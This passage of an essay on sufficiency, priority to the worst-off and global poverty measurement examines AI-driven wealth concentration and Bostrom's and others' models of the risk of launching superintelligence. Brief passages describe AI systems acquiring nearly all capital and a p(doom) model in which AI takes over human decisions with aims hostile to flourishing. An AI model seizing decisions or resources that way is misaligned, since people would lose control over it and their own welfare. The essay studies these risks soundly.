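Crisp finds a threshold based on needs too low. In a society of very wealthy people with a poor minority whose needs are all met, compassion would still be a reason for some transfers to the minority. Crisp prefers to set the threshold at a level of well-being at which a life is sufficiently good. Applying the same level to every creature can have odd results. If the threshold is 5, giving better biscuits to a contented dog at level 3 takes priority over relieving the considerable pain of 1,000 people at level 6. Crisp is prepared to take even this result seriously, though one could instead judge each being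 by how well it fares relative to an appropriate standard.

As the world gets richer, the amount of money people need to have enough can rise even if the level of well-being that counts as enough stays the same. Crisp thinks that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone, and would still be enough if we discovered that the universe contains trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. But if people can only apply for work or see a doctor through the internet, a life of the same quality costs more than it did before, because it requires a phone and a connection.

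Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* proposes two thresholds, a static one based on Crisp's view and a dynamic one that reflects relative fairness. The dynamic threshold brings back the comparisons between people that Frankfurt wanted to leave out. People could fall below it because others had become richer, even if their own lives had not changed.

Raising the threshold also changes what the score measures. In the five-person example, C has the smallest total shortfall at thresholds between 4 and 9 dollars a day, B between 9 and 118, and A above 118. Once the threshold is higher than everyone's income, the outcome with the smallest total shortfall is the one with the largest total income. The outcome that does nothing for the poorest person can therefore score best under a very generous threshold, unless we also give priority to the deepest shortfalls.

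### When a few people own nearly everything

In outcome A, raising everyone to 10 dollars a day would cost 12 dollars, about half a per cent of total income. If the richest person paid for it, that person would still have 89 per cent of all income. If the richest person's income were a hundred times larger, raising everyone to the same minimum would cost 0.006 per cent of total income. According to the negative thesis, once everyone had this minimum, no division of the remaining income would be unjust.

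Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain how AI could produce such an economy. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulation by the rich has tended to correct itself. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulates, each extra unit earns less and wages rise.

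The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. Accumulating capital lowers the share of income that goes to its owners if the elasticity is below one, and raises it if the elasticity is above one. The economist Brian Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below one. Trammell and Patel agree, citing a review of 2,419 estimates, but they expect nearly all income to go to the owners of capital once machines can do everything workers do. We can't use the existing estimates to predict whether this will happen, because they come from economies in which machines still required workers.

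The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Stock ownership is even more unequal, with a coefficient probably well over 0.9, and stocks would gain more from automation than cheap houses would. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, the coefficient for income would settle at a high level, such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

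Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing beyond that level, because some owners will save more or earn higher returns than others. Inequality can grow without limit while everyone who owns something becomes extremely rich. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, one growing by 20 per cent a year and the other by 15. After 50 years the first is 8.4 times as rich as the second, but the second is more than a thousand times as rich as at the start and has far more than enough by any ordinary standard.

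People who own nothing would earn nothing from investments, however high the returns, so they would depend on wages or transfers. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel don't claim that wages must collapse. They define full automation as production that doesn't require labour, and allow that people might still work for very high wages. Their argument is about shares of income and wealth, so it leaves open how many people would fall below a floor.

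Trammell and Patel's argument about poor countries bears more directly on the floor. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made their underused labour more productive. If machines can replace labour, poor countries lose this route to growth, and countries' relative incomes stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. A worldwide floor would then need continuing transfers between countries, which Trammell and Patel call an "even more utopian" hope than a global tax to limit inequality within them.

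The forecast also assumes that people remain the owners of capital and that governments don't redistribute much of it. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, questions the first assumption in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Kulveit expects AI systems to have better information than human investors in a fast-changing economy and to end up owning nearly all of the capital. If so, even today's rich might lose their fortunes, and taxing human owners would raise almost nothing.

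Scott Alexander is more hopeful in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an earlier essay with a similar forecast. He suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor "live like kings". He also thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax away permanent fortunes once the economy no longer needed capitalists for growth. This assumes that voters would still control the government, which people who worry about concentrated wealth doubt.

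### Power and status above the floor

Casal's counterexample to the negative thesis is a hospital that gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation that pays for visitors' rooms, delicious meals and the best films, and the administrators give all these luxuries to a few arbitrarily chosen patients. Everyone still has enough, but the decision is unfair. AI's gains above a generous floor could resemble the donation, especially if they went to whoever happened to own the right shares.

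Crisp suggests that fairness in this comparative sense may have begun as envy, which sympathy then extended into a general dislike of anyone doing better than anyone else. Crisp presents this only as a hypothesis that casts some doubt on the value of fairness. It does not refute Casal's case, because a patient can object that the administrators had no good reason for their choice without wanting the lucky few to lose their films.

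The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has developed limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. Two of her arguments are that the surplus could meet other people's urgent needs and that very large fortunes give their owners too much political influence. If AI makes everyone secure above a generous floor, the argument from urgent needs loses most of its force, but the argument from political influence becomes stronger because the fortunes would be much larger.

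Other people's wealth can also lower the value of what someone already has. Education is good in itself, but it also helps people more when they have more of it than their competitors. If some parents spend far more on their children's education, other children's chances of getting the best positions fall, even if their own schools get no worse. Full automation might end the competition for jobs, but people would still compete for public office and for land in the best places.

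Sufficientarians can reply that people who lack political influence or social standing don't have enough, whatever their income. Martha Nussbaum, for instance, sets a separate threshold for each of ten capabilities, including control over one's environment, so being far above one threshold doesn't make up for being below another. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that sufficientarians should also accept an upper limit on wealth, even though this seems to contradict the negative thesis.

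These replies rescue sufficientarianism by giving up much of what was distinctive about the negative thesis. How much political influence is enough depends on how much others have, so we can't set a threshold for it without looking at the distribution above that threshold. A vote and a modest donation may give someone a real say when the largest donor is a hundred times richer, and almost none when the largest donor is a billion times richer.

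The floor also might not last. The owners can afford it, since it costs them half a per cent of their income, but that doesn't give anyone below them a way to insist on it. Workers have power today because they can stop production by striking. Trammell and Patel accept that full automation would remove this power, but suggest that people might keep another, since "real power" can also consist in being able to destroy things. A floor that depends on such threats doesn't seem very secure. Kulveit replies that biological weapons mostly endanger people, and so would be little threat to states that run on machines. If the threats did work, states would have a reason to want fewer people around.

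Someone who accepts only the positive thesis can therefore still object to extreme concentrations of wealth because they endanger the floor. The Beverly Hills case doesn't count against this objection, because it leaves out what the super-rich could do to the rich or to everyone else. When Temkin (2003) challenged the case in *Egalitarianism Defended*, Crisp (2003) replied in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* that it was meant to isolate the relevant factors, and never to represent a possible situation in our own world.

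Limits on wealth have drawbacks too. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, but expect it to slow growth more than such taxes do now, because saving would itself drive growth in an automated economy. Owners could also move new investment to countries that don't tax it. Sufficientarians would accept slower growth as far as it made the floor higher or more secure. Egalitarians who value a narrower gap for its own sake could accept even slower growth, even if everyone already had enough.

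## Who are the worst-off, and how is their condition measured?

If the five people in the earlier example live in one rich country, the worst-off person may be an office worker who has lost a job to a machine, but if they are a sample of all humanity, that person is more likely to be a farmer who never had a salaried job. None of the formulas specifies whom to include, and all of them require figures for people whose living standards are hard to observe.

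### One country or the whole world

Rawls applied the difference principle within a single society. He accepted only a weaker duty towards poor countries, to help them until they could support decent institutions. The political philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge saw no good reason to limit the principle to one society. Beitz argued that trade and investment already join countries in a scheme of cooperation, so the principle should cover everyone who takes part. Pogge stressed that international rules help to keep people poor. For example, they allow whoever holds power in a country to sell its natural resources and keep the money.

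Thomas Nagel argued against this extension in 2005. On his view, we owe distributive justice to our fellow citizens because a state coerces us all and makes its laws in our name, and no world government does that. He held that we owe everyone else a minimal concern, which covers things like starvation and early death from easily preventable disease. Others take a middle position. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention Joshua Cohen, Charles Sabel and David Miller, who accept principles of global justice that are weaker than the ones that apply within a state.

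This disagreement matters less for the very worst-off. Hunger affects 650 million people, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the world economy falls far short even by the less demanding accounts. Nagel and Beitz could both support using AI's gains to end starvation. Once nobody was starving, though, Nagel could accept a rich country spending the rest of its gains on its own poor, while Beitz would still ask whether poorer people abroad should come first.

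### Five arguments for a worldwide claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five separate arguments that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, so the claim can still hold if some of the arguments fail.

The argument from human rights starts with people's claims to adequate food, health care, shelter and education. If a technology is necessary to meet these claims, or is the best feasible way to do so, people have a claim to it too. If their own state fails them, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help, including the companies that control the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary in this sense. They also admit that the argument is "capped", meaning that it weakens as people's basic needs are met and gives them no further claim once those needs are fully met. A better technology may raise the cap by raising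 the level of health or education that people can reasonably demand.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from beneficence relies on a modest principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice. An AI developer could object that advanced systems cost a great deal to build. The two authors reply that we should compare the cost with the size of the gain. It also seems important to separate the cost of building a system from the cost of sharing its benefits, which may be much smaller. But investors who expected to have to share the benefits might have funded less development, so the two costs are not entirely independent.

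Birthplace is a matter of luck, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, those with better luck have a reason to use technology to narrow the gap. This argument sets no upper limit on that effort, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what caused the inequality. Critics such as Robert Nozick deny that unfairness creates a duty for people who did nothing wrong. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have no decisive answer, beyond the fact that most people give weight to fairness in ordinary life.

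The fourth argument concerns the shared growth of knowledge. AI developers use centuries of mathematics and science, publicly funded research and a huge amount of other people's writing. Nozick held that people who passively receive a public benefit owe nothing for it, but these companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. A harder objection is that some people, such as young children and people on remote islands, have contributed little or nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so sharing with everyone is the best practical way to compensate contributors.

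The argument from economic justice resembles those of Beitz and Pogge. The rules of world trade and finance profoundly affect people who never agreed to them, and governments enforce them with sanctions. Such rules need a justification that everyone could accept, but the current rules often protect industries in rich countries in ways that harm poorer countries. Companies that profit from this system and can make up for some of its effects therefore have a reason to share.

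These arguments support giving everyone something, but they don't all support putting the worst-off first. The human-rights argument supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone. People with worse prospects have stronger claims under the argument from birthplace, and also under the argument from economic justice if we accept Beitz's version. The argument from shared knowledge could favor people who are better off, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that people who contributed more may deserve more, and the poorest have had the least chance to contribute. That argument is therefore probably a weak basis for judging AI by the condition of the worst-off.

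### A displaced worker and a farmer

Suppose AI replaces an office worker in a rich country and the worker's income falls from 120 dollars a day to 25, while a farmer in a poor country still lives on 2.50. The worker may now be among the worst-off in the rich country, so the outcome looks bad if we compare only people there. But if we compare everyone, the worker's loss doesn't affect the verdict, because the lowest income hasn't changed.

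The worker is poor by local standards but richer than most people alive. According to Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, around 80 per cent of the world lives on less than $30 a day, which is roughly the poverty line in high-income countries. Whether poverty is rising or falling also depends on the standard. In *On Measuring Global Poverty* (2020), the economist Martin Ravallion found that over thirty years the number of people who were poor by a single absolute global standard fell, while the number who were poor relative to the standard of their own country rose.

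A national comparison can reveal what a global one misses. Ravallion, Jolliffe and Margitic, in *Social Protection and Economic Development*, found that the lowest living standard in the United States had been falling for thirty years, although food stamps offset part of the fall. An American government has good reason to care about this, and special reason to compensate workers whom its own policies displaced. But a duty to compensate someone doesn't depend on that person being the worst-off, so we can accept that the government owes the displaced worker something and still count the farmer as worse off.

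### The three-dollar line

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into a common currency and took the median, which was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, then rounded it to $3.00. The line therefore reflects what governments in very poor countries regard as the minimum for food, clothing and shelter. The Bank also uses lines of $4.20 and $8.30 for richer developing countries.

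The dollars are "international" dollars, which adjust for purchasing power. Suppose a basket of goods costs $10 in the United States and 200 pesos in a poorer country. The purchasing-power rate is then 20 pesos to the dollar, even if banks exchange 50 pesos for a dollar. A person who spends 60 pesos a day counts as living on $3, not the $1.20 they would get at the bank rate. The $3 already accounts for lower prices, so living on $3 a day means living on about what $3 would buy in the United States. The adjustment is imperfect, because statisticians build these rates from prices and spending across whole economies, and the poorest people buy a different mix of goods.

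Until June 2025 the line was $2.15. The new line, new price data and new surveys together raised the number of people estimated to be below the line in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, though nobody had become poorer. Our World in Data (2025) notes that inflation explains only part of the increase in the line. Low-income countries had also improved their surveys, which recorded more consumption, and raised their national poverty lines accordingly.

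Survey questions can greatly affect poverty estimates, as they did in India. In the country's older surveys, people reported what they had consumed over the past 30 days. In the new one, they report on the past 7 days for perishable goods and the past year for some rare purchases, and recorded consumption is higher. Mostly because of this new Indian data, the estimated number of people below the $4.20 line fell by 180 million, even as the estimate for extreme poverty rose.

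The World Bank (2026) now estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of humanity, were extremely poor in 2024. The *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives 811 million for 2026, which is 13 million fewer. But between March and September 2026 the Bank lowered its 2024 estimate by 22.5 million, mainly because a new survey replaced an extrapolation for South Asia. A change of a few million from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence of whether AI, or anything else, is helping.

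The long-run change is far too large to be an error of this kind. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* reports that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from about 60 per cent in 1950 to 10 per cent in 2025. Progress has stalled, and if growth continues at the past decade's rates, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today.

The Bank's staff defend the $3 line in *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* as a way to track the people in greatest need and direct scarce money to them. This is a good reason to keep the line, but it doesn't make $3 a day enough to live on. About 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and a single shock could push most of them back into poverty.

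### Counting deprivations instead of dollars

Money is a poor measure of people's condition where there is no clinic or school to spend it on. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and researchers at Oxford therefore publish an index that counts deprivations directly. Its ten indicators fall into three equally weighted groups.

| Group | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
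| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

People count as poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least one third. A household reaches this level, whatever its income, if it has an undernourished child and nobody in it has completed six years of school. So does a household that lacks all six items in the last group, even if everyone in it is healthy and educated.

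UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.2 billion, or 18.9 per cent, are poor in this sense. More than half of them are children. The number has risen by 51.5 million since the previous update, the first rise since the index began in 2010, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). Population growth contributed to the rise, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026), so the larger number doesn't by itself mean that a person's risk of being poor has increased. The update also included new surveys from 13 countries, and some of the change may have happened years earlier.

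The index would register some benefits of AI that the $3 line misses. If better diagnosis prevented children's deaths in a village where incomes stayed the same, fewer households there would count as deprived. But the weights are a matter of judgement. A child's death in the past five years counts three times as much as cooking with wood, a ratio that any parent would be unlikely to accept.

### Has the lowest living standard risen?

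A poverty count can fall while the poorest people gain nothing. If the poverty line is $3 a day and everyone living on $2 to $3 rises above it, the count falls even if the people living on $1 still live on $1. In *Are the world's poorest being left behind?*, Ravallion (2016) tried to measure how the poorest were faring by estimating the "consumption floor", which is the lowest level at which anyone typically lives, not a promised minimum.

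We can't simply look up the lowest figure in a survey. Surveys typically ask about food over the past week or two, and someone may have had a bad week or misremembered. Ravallion wanted the lowest "permanent" consumption, which leaves out temporary ups and downs. He assumed that nobody whose recorded consumption was above a cut-off of $1.25 a day (the poverty line at the time, in 2005 prices) could really be the poorest person. Below the cut-off, the chance of being that person rises in proportion to the shortfall. If yᵢ is a person's recorded consumption and z is the cut-off, the chance is

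pᵢ = (z − yᵢ) / (sum of all shortfalls below z),

and the estimated floor is the sum of pᵢ × yᵢ over everyone below z.

Suppose a survey finds three people below the cut-off, at $0.25, $0.75 and $1.00. Their shortfalls are $1.00, $0.50 and $0.25, so their chances of being the poorest are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The estimated floor is $0.50. This is above the lowest recorded figure, which may be a fluke, but below the three people's average of $0.67.

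Ravallion applied the method to about 900 surveys from 125 developing countries. The table compares his estimates, in dollars a day at 2005 prices, with the poverty count over the same years.

| | 1981 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption | $2.70 | $5.23 |
| Share of people below $0.87 | 35.4% | 7.1% |
| Average for people below $1.25 | $0.73 | $0.88 |
| Estimated floor | $0.59 | $0.68 |

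Average consumption nearly doubled, and the number of people below $0.87 fell from 1,317 million to 423 million, but the floor rose by only 9 cents in thirty years. A government would have seen great success in this period if it counted the people below $0.87, but very little improvement if it looked only at the floor.

The estimate of the floor has a wide margin of error, from $0.47 to $0.87, but other evidence supports it. A separate calculation of the cost of bare survival, based on 2,100 calories a day and a few other essentials, gives $0.67. Ravallion also compared incomes at each point of the distribution and found that the very poorest gained close to nothing over the thirty years.

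The result depends on keeping the cut-off fixed. If all three people in the example doubled their consumption, to $0.50, $1.50 and $2.00, only the first would remain below $1.25, and the estimated floor would still be $0.50. So the method can miss a large improvement, though the problem is less severe in a big survey, where many people remain below the cut-off. When Ravallion instead defined the group that might contain the poorest person as the bottom 20 per cent in each year, the estimated floor was $0.37 in 1981 and nearly doubled by 2011. He prefers the fixed cut-off because fewer people are likely to live at the floor as a society gets richer. That seems right, but the finding that the floor hardly moved is less secure than the finding that the number of poor people fell.

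The floor can rise. In China it rose from $0.55 in 1981 to $0.80 in 2008, and in today's rich countries it more than doubled as they escaped extreme poverty. In *Lifting the Floor?*, Margitic and Ravallion (2018) found that countries with higher average incomes have higher floors, mostly for reasons other than public spending. Social assistance, which is mainly cash for the poor, raised the floor by only 1.5 cents a day on average. Ravallion (2020) studied 18 developing countries that had cut their poverty rate from over 10 per cent to under 3 per cent between 1981 and 2017. On average, their progress in reaching the poorest slowed once the rate had fallen to 3 per cent.

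The newest figures seem to show a similar pattern. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, published in November 2026, average consumption worldwide rose by about 70 per cent between 1990 and 2026, from $13 to $22 a day. For people in extreme poverty, it rose by about 10 per cent, from $1.80 to $1.95.

But this is an average for whoever is below $3 at the time, and people leave the group when they rise above that line. Suppose two people live on $1.50 and $2.90, and the second rises to $3.10. The average for the extreme poor falls from $2.20 to $1.50, although nobody has lost anything. This effect may explain part of the gap in the Bank's figures. Margitic and Ravallion recommend measuring the floor alongside the count, which is better than relying on either alone.

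### Choices that change the verdict

As Ravallion (2015) points out, Rawls insisted on some averaging when applying the difference principle, and spoke of "representative individuals" in the least advantaged position rather than a single person. Averaging is also more practical, because the poorest person on Earth at any moment may be a prisoner or someone trapped by a war, whom no AI policy is likely to reach. If we judged by that person alone, we would rate nearly all policies as equal.

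We could look instead at the poorest tenth of humanity, which is now almost exactly the group living on less than $3 a day. A fixed share also avoids the problem of people leaving the group as they get richer. But suppose a programme gave an extra dollar a day to nine out of ten people in this tenth and missed the most isolated. The group's average would rise by 90 cents a day, but the lowest level would not change. An average for the poorest tenth is easier to measure and to influence, but it allows a government to ignore the people who are hardest to help.

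Who is worst-off also depends on the period measured. Imagine a clerk in a poor country who normally lives on 8 dollars a day, loses the job to AI and spends a year on 2 dollars a day before finding another. A farmer nearby lives on 2.50 dollars a day every year. The clerk is worse off during that year, but the farmer is much worse off over a lifetime. The lifetime seems the better measure for judging whole futures, because we care about how people's lives go. The year matters more for emergency relief, since a good income later doesn't help a person who can't eat this month.

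A lifetime view also counts people who die young. A child who dies at three has surely had one of the worst lives in any distribution, even if the family was not especially poor. But surveys record the consumption of the living, so if the poorest child in a village dies, the lowest recorded level may rise. A famine could therefore look like progress if measured by income alone. Ravallion acknowledges that people near the floor are less likely to survive. They may also have more children, and he leaves the net effect for future research.

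Even good surveys miss people. The World Bank will publish a global figure if recent surveys cover just over half of both the world's population and the people in low- and lower-middle-income countries. In the 2025 update, the Bank couldn't report a recent figure for sub-Saharan Africa, partly because it had no recent data for Nigeria. By September 2026 it had enough surveys for every region, but meeting the Bank's requirements can still leave large gaps. Wars also make it hard to survey places where many of the poorest live.

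Household surveys also can't easily reach people who live outside households, such as those sleeping on the street or living in institutions. Statisticians divide a household's total consumption by the number of members, as if everyone got an equal share. If a family averages $3.50 per person a day and the grandmother eats last, she may be living on less than $3, but statisticians still count her as above the $3 poverty line.

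## What does the standard recommend when AI may bring catastrophe?

We ranked outcomes A, B and C as if everyone's income were certain. But advanced AI might make the poorest people much richer, or it might kill everyone, so we also have to rank gambles. People who want to give priority to the worse off can disagree about how to rank them.

### Priority before or after the gamble

Suppose we can toss a fair coin that will leave one of two people at a well-being of 9 and the other at 1, or we can have 4 for both with certainty. The ex ante view applies the priority function g to each person's expected well-being, as in one of the answers to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, and adds up the results. The ex post view applies g to the levels people end up with, adds those up, and then averages over the possible results. Writing E for an expected value, the two scores are

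ex ante: W = g(E[u₁]) + g(E[u₂]) + … + g(E[uₙ])

ex post: W = E[g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)].

Let g be the natural logarithm. Each person can expect 5 from the coin toss, so its ex ante score is 2 ln 5 = 3.22, compared with 2 ln 4 = 2.77 for the certain 4. The coin toss is therefore better on the ex ante view. But however the coin lands, one person will be at 9 and the other at 1, so its ex post score is only ln 9 + ln 1 = 2.20, and the certain 4 is better on the ex post view. If g were the square root, the two options would tie ex post, so the two views disagree here only if g gives more priority to the worse off than the square root does.

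The ex post view rejects the coin toss even though both people expect more from it. It therefore violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which holds that an option is better if it gives everyone a higher expectation. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, calls this a standard objection, but argues that the ex ante view also violates a version of the principle when choices come one after another. In the coin toss, this could happen if we could still move both people to 4 after the coin has landed. Nothing is uncertain by then, so the ex ante view would favour moving them. A planner who follows the ex ante view at every step ends up with 4 for both people, although both expected more from the coin toss.

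It also seems odd to choose the coin when we know the result will be worse than 4 and 4, judged by the same g. In a harsher case, we can give Ann 9 and Bob 1, or toss a coin to decide who gets 8 and who gets 1. The ex ante view favours the coin, even though both the total and the priority score are certain to be lower. One reply, from the online discussion *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative leaning utilitarianism*, is in effect that Bob could call the fixed arrangement unfair, while Ann couldn't say the same of the coin. That may be a good reason to toss the coin, but it concerns fair chances and doesn't help whoever ends up at 1.

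### Bostrom's timing model

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it means that some people die who could have been saved, and people who are old, ill or very poor are most at risk. But rushing it exposes everyone to a greater risk of catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these risks for people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

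His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, so the very high figure depends on the assumption that medicine would defeat ageing.

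The timing model lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which it falls. The expected years of life from launching at time t are

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The term before the plus sign is the number of years people live while they wait. The term after it is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. If the risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months.

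A fuller version discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, assumes life after success is twice as good, and gives each extra year somewhat less value than the one before. The table shows this version's results for two speeds of safety research, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait, risk falls 10% a year | Risk at launch | Best wait, risk falls 50% a year | Risk at launch |
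|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 5.0% | 4.4 months | 3.9% |
| 20% | 1.1 years | 17.9% | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 20.6% | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 80% | 12.5 years | 21.4% | 4.2 years | 4.2% |

With the slower research, people would still face about a one-in-five chance of extinction even after waiting the best length of time, unless the risk was low to begin with. Bostrom expects research to speed up once safety researchers can study the finished system. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

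### Does priority to the worse off favour speed?

Bostrom argues, without calculating the effect, that giving priority to the worse off shortens the optimal wait before launching transformative AI. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and people who are old or ill may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Bostrom also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, although the gap is narrower because poor countries have younger populations.

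The argument also depends on how lifespan affects how badly off a person is. If people with few years left are worse off, the old get more weight and the case for speed is stronger. If a life is already full at about 70, the young are worse off, and the best time to launch is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this second view because a successful launch would free old age from illness and decline. He finds it more plausible to consider the total length of a life, but admits that it isn't obvious whether this favors speed or waiting in poor countries, where many children die young.

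Throughout, he gives extra weight to badly off people's interest in the gamble, which is in effect the ex ante view. The ex post view can give the opposite answer. Suppose a poor person is at 1 and a rich person at 9. A catastrophe would put both at 0, and success would put both at 16. The poor person gains in expectation if the risk is below 94 per cent, and the rich person only if it is below 44 per cent. The table shows the highest risk acceptable under each rule, with the square root as g. In the last column, success instead leaves the poor person at 1 and puts the rich person at 31, which keeps the total the same.

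| Rule | Both reach 16 | Only the rich person gains |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 69% | 69% |
| Ex ante priority | 75% | 63% |
| Ex post priority | 50% | 39% |
| Maximin (lowest expected level) | 94% | none |

When both people gain, ex ante priority permits more risk than utilitarianism does, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument. Ex post priority permits less, because a catastrophe would leave both people extremely badly off, and losses at the lowest levels of wellbeing count most. Maximin permits a 94 per cent chance of killing everyone when the poor person stands to gain, and no risk otherwise.

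Bostrom's own results also suggest that priority to the worse off can lengthen the wait when it is applied ex post. Giving each extra year of life less value than the one before has much the same mathematical effect as ex post priority among people who are otherwise alike. When he adds this to the model, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. People who die during the wait also end up badly off, so ex post priority doesn't always favour delay.

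### How much risk is growth worth?

Much of the case for speed depends on longer lives. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts by asking how much risk we should take for higher consumption alone. In his model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction k and brings a chance δ of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ k,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. As people get richer, another dollar does less for them and staying alive is worth more dollars, so v(c) rises until the risk is no longer worth taking.

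How long it is worth using AI despite the risk of extinction depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit, while at 2 it approaches a ceiling. Suppose AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent. Under logarithmic utility, it is best to use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, AI isn't worth using at either curvature.

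Jones also considers a risk that we face only once, when we first adopt AI. With a curvature of 2, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9 per cent, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, which helps to explain why Bostrom's limits are so high.

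*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, breaks the risk into steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions from people with probability p₂. Its aims conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that it can't correct them when circumstances change. The chance of doom is then

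p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

or about 19 per cent if each probability is one half. Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of immediate extinction would be worth taking for growth of 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. With future well-being discounted at 3 per cent a year, the answer is 45 per cent for logarithmic utility and about one in 100,000 for a curvature of 2, which they regard as realistic.

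The second figure is so low mainly because the person in the model is so rich. The published results imply that this person starts with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life has no value, and so has almost nothing to gain from more. If that level is instead set at one dollar a day, the same formula implies that an average American on 110 dollars a day should accept a risk of about 0.5 per cent. Someone on 2 dollars a day should accept 28 per cent, provided that their consumption also grows by 30 per cent a year.

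Jones likewise expects people in the poorest countries to be more willing to gamble, but his formula is a bad guide to how much more. With a curvature of 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $16 a day. That includes everyone below the World Bank's $8.30 line, and very few of them would say this of their own lives. Jones fitted the formula to the average American, and it shouldn't be used to decide what risks the poorest people ought to take.

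Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, even with logarithmic utility, giving up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year would be worthwhile to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Someone living on 2 dollars a day would be left with 25 cents, too little to survive on. If safety is worth anything close to that much, anyone who cares about the worst-off should want richer people to pay for it.

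### Conditions on the case for speed

A poor person who will get none of AI's gains has no reason to accept any of its risks. Bostrom sets aside the question of who benefits, and his model gives everyone the same 1,400 years. Whether the new medicine reaches poor people at all matters much more than how late it arrives. If it reached them 20 years after everyone else, the highest risk worth taking for them in the simplest model would fall only from 97 per cent to about 95. The record of AI so far is only a limited guide to whether it will reach them.

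Delay also harms the poor less if richer people help them in the meantime. Existing medicine could prevent many of their early deaths, so part of the harm from waiting comes from not sharing it. Sharing medicine would not cure ageing today, but Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could make a much longer wait worthwhile.

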